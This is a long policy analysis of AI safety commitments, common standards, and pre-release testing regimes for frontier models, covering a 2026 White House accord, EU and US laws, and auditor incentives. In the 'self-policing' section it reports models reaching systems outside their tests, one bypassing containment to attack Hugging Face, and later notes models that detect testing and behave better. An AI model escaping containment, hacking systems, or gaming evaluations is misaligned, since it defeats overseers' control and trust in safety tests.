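In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies, including Zhipu AI from China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more companies joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

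Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an order, signed the same day, that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI (also called SpaceXAI), Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and company president Greg Brockman for OpenAI.

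The text fills about a page. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), it has four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
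3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The table compares the main terms.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
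| Testing | By staff and outsiders, for listed dangers | Risk assessment before and during deployment | Monitoring in training and deployment |
| Outside checks | Outsiders help to test models | Companies explain what part outsiders play, if any | Independent auditor or evaluator |
| Duty to stop | None | If risks stay above the company's own thresholds | None |
| Publication | Capabilities, limits and safety tests | Safety framework | None required |
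| Deadline | None for particular steps | February 2025, for the framework | None |

The 2026 accord has the strongest provisions for checking whether companies comply. Under the 2023 commitments, outside experts helped to test models, but nobody was responsible for checking whether companies had kept their other promises. An auditor who reports to independent directors could do some of that checking.

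How firmly the companies have bound themselves is less clear. webindia123 describes the four layers as mandatory, whereas Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that companies "should" establish them. The text ends more firmly, stating that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it.

The accord also does not address the pace of development, although several of the executives had been calling for a slowdown. A company could put all four layers in place and still train its next model as fast as it liked. The accord also sets no deadline, so a company could hire its first auditor in 2028 and claim to have kept its commitment. None of the layers involves the government. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump had signed an order in June on voluntary federal review of new models, and that Anthropic, OpenAI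 and Google all welcomed the order.

The auditor assesses only whether the controls operate "as intended". Each company decides what it intends, so a company with weak controls that work could pass, while one with ambitious controls that sometimes fail might not. The chemical industry's Responsible Care codes had a similar weakness.

The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could fill some of these gaps, though the meetings carry some antitrust risk.

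### How companies kept the earlier promises

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 items, such as having a program to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence of each in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately gave each company a 1 or a 0 on every item. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the full team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

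The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The individual scores fit the lower figure, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three requirements and the other two companies with scores above zero can have met only one each.

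A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. High scores can also mislead. The average for labeling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because half the companies didn't make models that produce either. The team also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere.

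Still, the pattern is what one might expect from competing companies. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had empowered a trust and safety team, which is a bad sign for the second layer of the 2026 accord.

The study can't show whether companies became more careful because of their promises. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's practices already suited the commitments better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other companies 41%, which may have a similar explanation. To separate a promise's effect from what a company would have done anyway, Wang and colleagues recommend that each signatory publish a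 report after, say, six months, stating what it has changed.

The Seoul deadline was easier to check. In March 2025, a month after it passed, the evaluation group METR found that 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by then had published frontier safety policies. The 12 included all the leading American developers, although xAI had published only a draft. None of the Chinese signatories had published one. METR's count doesn't show whether the companies would follow their policies.

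The promise to stop is the part of the Seoul commitments most relevant to racing, but it depends on thresholds that each company sets and can change. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training past a certain threshold. Publishing its policies didn't prevent this, but it let reporters compare the new version with the old one.

### The accord's first two months

Anthropic has taken the clearest step since the signing. By November it had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei wrote that the accord had advocated similar steps across the industry. But he had committed Anthropic to working with them before the accord existed, so the accord probably didn't cause it. In the same essay he proposed legislation that would require testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the pace of AI development.

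The accord is harder to credit with changes at the other companies, because they had adopted several of its practices before signing (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). They also don't have to publish what they have done since, so an outsider can't easily tell a company that has added an auditor and a board committee from one that has done nothing.

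Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The accord does not give any such government body a role in checking the companies.

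### Self-policing or a start

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" and reports the following reactions. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

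Sacks's view has some support in the text, since the signatories accept responsibility for their own technology and promise to act even if no law requires it. Amodei can point to another sentence, which says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The text doesn't say what would prompt that.

Executives can care about their reputations, and people in other industries have kept voluntary promises for decades. Newsweek therefore went too far when it argued, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), that morality was perhaps the last word one might associate with American boardrooms. But the utilities that kept such promises by letting rivals inspect their nuclear plants also answered to an insurer and a regulator.

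Recent incidents give a better reason for doubt. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all reported models reaching systems outside their tests. The model behind the Hugging Face attack bypassed OpenAI's mechanism for keeping it off the open web. The accord's second and third layers could help with such failures if the checkers were skilled enough to find the weakness in time.

According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is true, a team that finds problems isn't enough, because executives can overrule it. The board committee would matter most then, but only if it were willing to delay a profitable model.

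The accord also does little about foreign competition, because all six companies are American. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump rejected such cooperation at about the time he announced the accord. But the two governments had recently made some progress, and Amodei welcomed White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

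### What a promise can change

A brokered promise helps mainly by reducing companies' distrust of their rivals. In the version of the two-company race where one careless company creates the whole 8% risk of disaster, the prize is 100 and each company loses 300 in a disaster. A company then takes care only if it is more than 83% sure that its rival will too.

Suppose each company starts out 70% confident that the other will take care. Taking care is then worth 36.8 to it and cutting care is worth 40, so both cut care. If a joint promise raises that confidence to 90%, taking care is worth 45.6 and cutting care is worth 44, so both companies prefer to be careful even without the threat of a fine. A vague promise with no checks would probably raise confidence less, and a company that saw its rivals ignore the last promise may not believe the next one.

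The confidence a company needs grows with the first-mover reward. With the other numbers unchanged, it equals the prize divided by 120:

| Prize | Confidence needed that the rival is careful |
|---|---|
| 60 | 50% |
| 100 | 83% |
| 110 | 92% |
| Over 120 | No amount is enough |

Above 120, a company gains by taking less care even if it is certain that its rival will keep the promise, because breaking its own promise gives it a 70% chance of winning. This is a serious problem for AI, where a compounding lead could make coming first worth far more than one product's sales.

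A promise can still help in that case if a company expects to lose something by breaking it. With a prize of 150, a company whose rival is careful gets 81 by cutting care and 75 by keeping its promise, so an expected loss of more than 6 would remove the temptation. Losing customers or staff might be enough if outsiders could see the breach. But if the rival is careless, a company gains 30 by cutting care, so a penalty large enough to keep two careful companies to their promises may be too small to make them careful again once both have cut care.

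## Common safety standards

Two companies can promise to take equal care and mean quite different things by it. A common standard leaves less room for this because it fixes four things in advance:

- Risk categories are the dangers that every company must look for, such as help with biological weapons.
- Thresholds are the levels of ability at which a model counts as dangerous.
- Required safeguards are what a company must have in place before it develops or sells such a model.
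- Reporting rules settle what the company must disclose, to whom and how soon.

A safety standard specifies which results from tests of a model's capabilities are bad enough to require action, and what the company has to do about them.

Frontier developers already have frameworks with these parts, but each wrote its own with different thresholds, so a company that reports being "below the threshold" tells its rivals little about how careful it is. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both watch for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its top threshold at a superhuman AI researcher, or at AI that produces new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic sets its threshold at AI that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost,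 or at a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due to automation. If AI tripled the pace of research, Anthropic would probably have crossed its threshold, but OpenAI might not have. Google DeepMind (2025) uses a third scale, and in April 2026 it added a tier for less extreme risks.

### Who writes the standard

The European Union has the most developed common standard for frontier models, the safety and security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counts 40 measures in the final version, including those in separate chapters on transparency and copyright. The safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: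 weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. But each company sets its own thresholds and gives reasons for them, so the standard is only partly common.

American standards have come mostly from the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes guidance on testing and safety frameworks, and its members exchange information about threats. It has no power to inspect members' models or impose fines.

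Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares stronger proposals that the heads of three companies made that year. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that, from its first day, could block a release. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, and make them comply by controlling their access to frontier models and markets.

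In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modeled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers. The industry would provide most of its funding, and the federal government would oversee it. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, companies would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in AI development.

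The White House drafted an order for a joint public-private body, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. 李 reports that SAFA would support outside testing, write rules for reporting accidents, accredit auditors and specify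 how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself.

Companies know the technology best, but they also have the most to gain from a lenient standard. AI executives offered to share standard-setting with the G7 governments, and Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting, provided governments and civil society took part. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have government define the hazards instead. Within six months, federal agencies and national laboratories would publish a scale of hazard levels with safeguards for each, like the scales officials already use for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

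### Setting the level and keeping it current

A common standard has to suit companies with different costs. Suppose it sets a minimum number of weeks of safety work before each release, and three companies would accept at most 12, 8 and 3 weeks. If all three must agree, they will settle on 3. If the first two can outvote the third, they might choose 8, but if the standards body is voluntary, the third can leave and release its models five weeks sooner than the others.

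A company that wants a strict standard, such as a 12-week requirement, may be the most careful. It may also be the leader, with a large safety team that has already done the work, so the standard would slow its rivals more. A trailing company has the opposite incentive and may call a reasonable rule excessive. Independent drafters can ask both companies for evidence of their costs, which is harder to do if the leading companies write the standard.

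A standard for AI also goes out of date quickly. Hassabis suggests revising the tests perhaps every quarter. Companies can revise their own policies even faster. Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026. In the last, it again rewrote its threshold for automated research, which had "proven difficult to operationalize". Frequent revision lets companies correct such mistakes, but it also gives them more chances to weaken rules that have become burdensome.

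Hassabis would count a model as "frontier" if it scored above certain thresholds on a set of benchmarks, and would update those thresholds as AI improved. Updating them makes sense for deciding which models need the newest tests. But if the thresholds for safeguards rise as the best models improve, a model that was dangerous enough to need safeguards last year could be exempt this year without being any safer. Those thresholds should therefore depend on how dangerous a model is, and rise only if society's defenses have improved.

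### Making it binding

The EU made its standard, the Code of Practice, binding indirectly. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the Code gives them a recognized way to show they have done so. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them with fines starting a year later.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Euronews reported that Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created "legal uncertainties" and included measures that went far beyond the EU's AI Act. No leading Chinese developer is on the list.

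A company that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the law and show by other means that it complies, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. This is a good way to attract signatures without making the Code compulsory, but it works only because a law already backs the Code, and SAFA would have no such law behind it.

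California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They choose their own thresholds and safeguards, but must describe how they take account of national and international standards and industry best practices. A widely accepted standard could therefore gain some legal force in California even if a private body wrote it. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar.

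| | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties cover | Models normally trained with over 10²⁵ operations | Developers with revenue over $500 million and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Who sets thresholds | Each company, subject to challenge by EU officials | Each company | Each company |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
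| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than an hour, so the American fines alone would hardly deter it from rushing an important release. The largest European fine would cost it 11 days' revenue.

These laws have also pushed companies toward describing their practices in the same terms. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit both SB 53 and the EU Code (OpenAI, 2026). But the document also notes that OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas SB 53's threshold is more than 50 deaths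 or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Even a self-regulator with legal backing can be lenient. In *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), a former head of enforcement at FINRA complains that its fines are so low that some large brokerages would rather pay them than pay for compliance. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label brokerages as high-risk, it labeled none, though a consulting firm that advises on securities lawsuits thought at least 13 deserved the label. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called for independent audits and a clear timetable for making Hassabis's plan mandatory.

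### Clauses that depend on rivals

A company may accept a strict standard and still reserve the right to relax it if a competitor doesn't follow suit. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 contains the plainest example. If another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

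- It judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- It acknowledges the change publicly.
- It stays "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to prove it.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared, but there is a reasonable argument for it. If terrorists can already get help from a careless company's model, a careful company that turns away legitimate users to stop those terrorists loses business and may prevent very little harm.

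Every careful company can use the same reasoning to justify weaker safeguards, and the added risks accumulate. Suppose an attacker tries four companies' models, whose safeguards fail independently. Three careful companies' safeguards each fail 1% of the time, and a careless company's fail half the time. The attacker then gets help from at least one model 51.5% of the time. If one careful company lets its failure rate rise to 10%, the attacker's chance rises to 55.9%. That company might call the increase small, and its safeguards would still fail far less often than the careless company's. But if all three careful companies do the same, the attacker's chance rises to 63.6%.

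If the careless company then improves so that its safeguards fail only 1% of the time, the attacker's chance of success falls to 27.8%. It would have been 3.9% if the other three companies had never relaxed their safeguards. OpenAI's clause does not require the company to restore its safeguards once the rival has improved, so the added risk could remain.

The argument for the clause also applies only to misuse, where an attacker can switch to the weakest model. A model that escapes its developer's control is an extra danger however many others have escaped. OpenAI's clause covers weapons and hacking, where the case for it is better, but it also covers AI self-improvement. OpenAI also counts the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. A rival's carelessness could influence that judgment without any public announcement, because the three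 conditions apply only to a formal adjustment.

Anthropic's 2026 policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could automate research, the policy recommends that every developer have security roughly at the second-highest of the five levels defined by the research organization RAND. Anthropic itself commits only to ambitious security research and other specified work. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticizes the company for abandoning a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake.

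Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model when it is clearly ahead lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A careless rival could end the delay by catching up. Anthropic wouldn't then have to show that it was still more protective than that rival, as OpenAI would have to in the same situation.

But Anthropic's policy can also spread good practice. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is much better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost. Its promise to match careful competitors' precautions depends on strong evidence about all of them. A common standard with outside checks could provide that evidence, but the promise would not apply if even one frontier developer, perhaps in China, refused to take part.

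Under the EU Code's central rule, a signatory may go ahead only if it judges the risks from its own model acceptable, however careless its rivals are. The Code does allow a lighter assessment for a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model", but the signatory must know that reference model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. A rival's reckless release would not qualify. SB 53 is weaker on this point because it does not forbid clauses like OpenAI's, as long as the company publishes them.

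Drafters could limit the damage by setting minimum safeguards that apply no matter what a company's rivals do. If they wanted an emergency exception, they could let a regulator grant it for a few months, after which every company would have to restore its safeguards.

### The charge that standards shut out entrants

Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. Startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 20% for one with $100 million. Critics fear regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to protect themselves.

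The usual way to avoid burdening small companies with safety standards is to exempt them. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, Anthropic asks regulators in its policy to spare smaller developers unnecessary work, and SB 53 uses a revenue threshold. A shared standard can also save a new company money, because the company doesn't have to develop its own safety framework.

This answers the charge fairly well for a startup that builds products on other companies' models. It is less convincing for a challenger about to reach the frontier, which would face the full cost just as it began to threaten the leaders. Open-source developers can't monitor users or withdraw a model once they publish its weights, so a standard that requires either would effectively ban them. A ban may be right for a very dangerous model, but officials should decide that openly. 李 reports a worry that SAFA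 could make it hard for open-source developers even to help write the rules. Neither Meta nor many of these developers were expected to be in SAFA's first round of assessments.

Exempting companies with low revenue also creates a safety risk, because a small company can train a dangerous model. Shutting out new companies might reduce racing, since extra competitors usually make a race more dangerous in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. But a standard that worked mainly by shutting them out would slowly consolidate the industry, with many of the same drawbacks as a merger.

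### What companies can still race on

Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have argued that industry-led standards could prevent a "race to the bottom". A standard can do this only for the precautions it covers. In the earlier race between two companies, a company that cut care gained 20 and lost 8. If a strictly enforced standard covers half of the precautions, and the effects divide evenly, a company can still cut the other half, gaining 10 and losing 4. Cutting them leaves it 6 ahead, so both companies still cut the precautions that the standard doesn't cover.

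The largest gap in common safety standards is that they don't limit speed. A company that meets every requirement may train its next model as soon as it likes, and a compounding lead gives it good reason to hurry. It can also rush the required work by writing a thin safety report or looking less hard for abilities that would put its model over a threshold. Standards that take effect only at release leave a company free to use a dangerous model internally, including to build the next one. The EU Code and SB 53 cover some internal risks, but SB 53 mainly requires the company to assess and report them.

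Kahn notes that a standard for the American market could bind foreign companies that wanted American customers, but it would not apply to a model that a foreign government built for its own use.

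## Required tests before release

Frontier developers already test their models before release, but each company decides how long to test and what to do about a bad result, so a company can release sooner by hurrying. If every company had to pass the same test, as makers of drugs and aircraft do, companies would gain less by hurrying, because one that skimped on safety work might fail and have to do the work anyway.

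The effect of a test depends on how often it catches careless companies and how far failing sets them back. In the two-company race for a prize of 100, a company with a careful rival can expect 50 if it takes care and 62 if it cuts care. If it fails the test, it has to fix its model, which removes the extra risk of disaster. If the repair takes only as long as the company saved by cutting care, its expected prize returns to 50. It then loses nothing by trying, so it will cut care unless the test catches every careless company. If failing instead leaves it behind, with a 30% chance of winning, it can expect only 30, and taking care becomes the better choice once the test catches more than three in eight careless companies. An imperfect test can therefore be enough, as long as failing and trying again takes longer than doing the work properly the first time.

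A required test also reassures each company about its rivals, because they all face the same examiner. Requiring the test needs no antitrust exemption. Like a common standard, it would bind Chinese developers only if they wanted American customers.

### The voluntary program

The US government already tests some models before release, but no law requires companies to take part. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates advanced AI models, has agreements with major developers. CAISI's tests focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

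On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order that adds a second program, limited to hacking. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners", outside organizations that get the model early. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorize any mandatory license or clearance.

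The program gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give it to other trusted partners, though people often describe it as a 30-day review before release. If those partners were due to get a model on October 1, officials could have it from September 1, and the company could sell it to the public whenever it liked after that. The order sets no minimum, so a company could offer only a few days.

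A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported fears that a longer window would delay products or stop companies from sharing models with allied countries that run their own tests. Trump canceled the signing of the earlier version because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, PBS reported.

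The complaint about delay is stronger against voluntary testing than against required testing, because a company that chooses to wait can fall behind one that doesn't. But required testing would still delay products for customers, and a Chinese developer might not wait at all.

### What the proposed laws would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act two days after the order, Roll Call (2026) reported. The draft would require large developers to write and carry out plans for dealing with risks before they released new models, and would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the draft would require outside audits, but its federal testing program would be voluntary,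 according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

In July the sponsors turned the part about frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The largest developers would have to hire a licensed private verifier to continually assess whether their precautions were adequate. If the verifier found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model.

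The companies have made proposals too. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyzes a blueprint that OpenAI published in June. The blueprint would require CAISI to test the most capable models before public release, once the agency had enough staff and expertise, but CAISI could only recommend changes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for rules closer to aviation regulation, with compulsory testing and government power to block or reverse the release of a model that fell short.

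Anthropic later gave lawmakers a confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the coverage. Under the bill, private evaluators would periodically examine companies and their models. If they found a sufficiently grave and imminent risk, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt the model.

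| | Must a model pass a test before release? | Who tests? | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order | No | Federal agencies | The order adds no such power |
| OpenAI's blueprint | It must take one, but need not pass | CAISI | No |
| FRONTIER Act | No, but the largest developers face continuing assessment | Licensed private verifiers | Yes, if the commerce secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
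| Anthropic's draft bill | No, but evaluators examine models periodically | Registered private evaluators | Yes, if a judge agrees |
| Amodei's essay | Yes | A government agency or authorized private evaluators | Yes, if the risks are unacceptable |

Amodei's essay is the only one of the five that describes a rule requiring a company to show that its model is safe before releasing it, as an aircraft maker must before selling a new plane. Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill, a company could release its model unless somebody else showed that it was dangerous. Anthropic's bill is therefore weaker on this point than the essay its chief executive had published a few months earlier.

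### Which models, and which dangers

Most proposals cover models based partly on the computing power used to train them, because officials can measure it before anyone knows what the model can do. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic (2026) suggested 10²⁵ in its *Advanced AI Framework* and warned that dangerous models may take less computing power to train in future.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) handles efficiency gains badly, because it lets officials raise its computing-power threshold but not lower it. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given model every year. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 0.75 × 10²⁶ in two years. It would be just as dangerous, but the law would no longer cover it unless Congress changed the threshold.

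The bill's financial thresholds also leave a gap. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a company needs a verifier only if, over three years, it has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. A research company with $20 billion to spend but no revenue would be exempt. Anthropic's framework would cover it, because that framework applies to developers that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

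Small updates are another problem because they add up. If each one improves a model by 3% and none is large enough to require a new test, ten of them make the model about 34% better than the version that passed. The FRONTIER Act leaves it to officials to define which changes count as substantial.

Anthropic's framework lists four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Testers have the most experience with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but Khan points out that even those testing methods aren't settled, and that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. A law requiring a test for self-improvement can't bind anyone until somebody works out what to measure.

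Companies may also train their models to pass the specific tests. A developer that knows the questions about biological weapons can teach its model to refuse those while leaving it willing to answer similar ones, so the model passes without being much safer. Testers can make this harder by keeping the questions secret, changing them often, and examining a version without safeguards to see what the model can do. The June order's tests are classified, which helps keep the questions secret but makes it harder for a company to challenge a result. Secrecy also does little against a model that recognizes it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

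### Who tests, and who pays

Private evaluators make sense when there is too much work for a government agency. Khan notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government might find it quicker to test their models itself than to build and license a new profession. Officials can also use classified information about weapons. But the government would need to hire people who understand frontier models, most of whom work for those developers.

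If companies pay private evaluators, the evaluators have a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test an alternative on about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. It had four parts:

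- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers measured some of the same plants again to check the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so incompetence alone doesn't explain the old results.

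The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much central payment would achieve alone. But it casts doubt on the safeguard in Anthropic's draft bill, which would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. A company could still choose a lenient evaluator and hire it again the next year. Bot Mutiny reports that TechCrunch also questioned whether the draft would keep payments from influencing evaluations. Anthropic's own framework had suggested better protection, including a common industry fund and random assignment of highly rated evaluators in important cases.

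The FRONTIER Act would instead let officials revoke a verifier's license if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems, but the penalty may come only after something has gone wrong. Officials could catch lenient verifiers sooner by repeating a random sample of their tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

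Repeat tests would be less conclusive for AI than for pollution, because a chimney emits a measurable amount of dust, while two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model would help a terrorist. With five developers and perhaps as few qualified evaluators, randomly assigned evaluators would also face the same companies repeatedly.

### When the tester runs late

A test needs a deadline, or an agency could block a model by never finishing the test. Under OpenAI's blueprint, if CAISI missed the deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. If CAISI could finish two tests a month and companies submitted three models a month, one model in three would be released without a completed test. Missed deadlines would be most common when companies were releasing models fastest, which is when racing is likely to be worst.

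Companies might also learn to exploit the deadline. A developer could submit its model when the testers are busy, or answer their questions slowly until the deadline passes.

The $100 million a year in the Great American AI Act draft may not buy enough capacity. Khan expects the main costs to be secure computing facilities and experts who could earn far more in industry. If each expert costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, 200 of them would use up the whole budget.

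Khan suggests a limited extension if the testers miss their deadline. The clock could also stop whenever the company withheld something the testers needed. Barring release until testing is finished would be safer, but it would let politicians delay every company's products by cutting the testing agency's budget. Waiting also creates a safety risk when defenders need a new model to find weaknesses in their own software. After an extension of, say, 30 days, a named official would decide whether the model could be released, which would at least make somebody responsible if it were released untested.

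### What happens after a failure

In OpenAI's version, a developer could release a model that had done badly on the tests if it published the findings and explained its response. Customers might then avoid the model, and victims could sue if it caused harm. Those risks might deter a company from releasing the model if its customers have good alternatives. But this approach is a poor defense against a catastrophe, because neither disclosure nor a lawsuit can undo one, as Khan argues.

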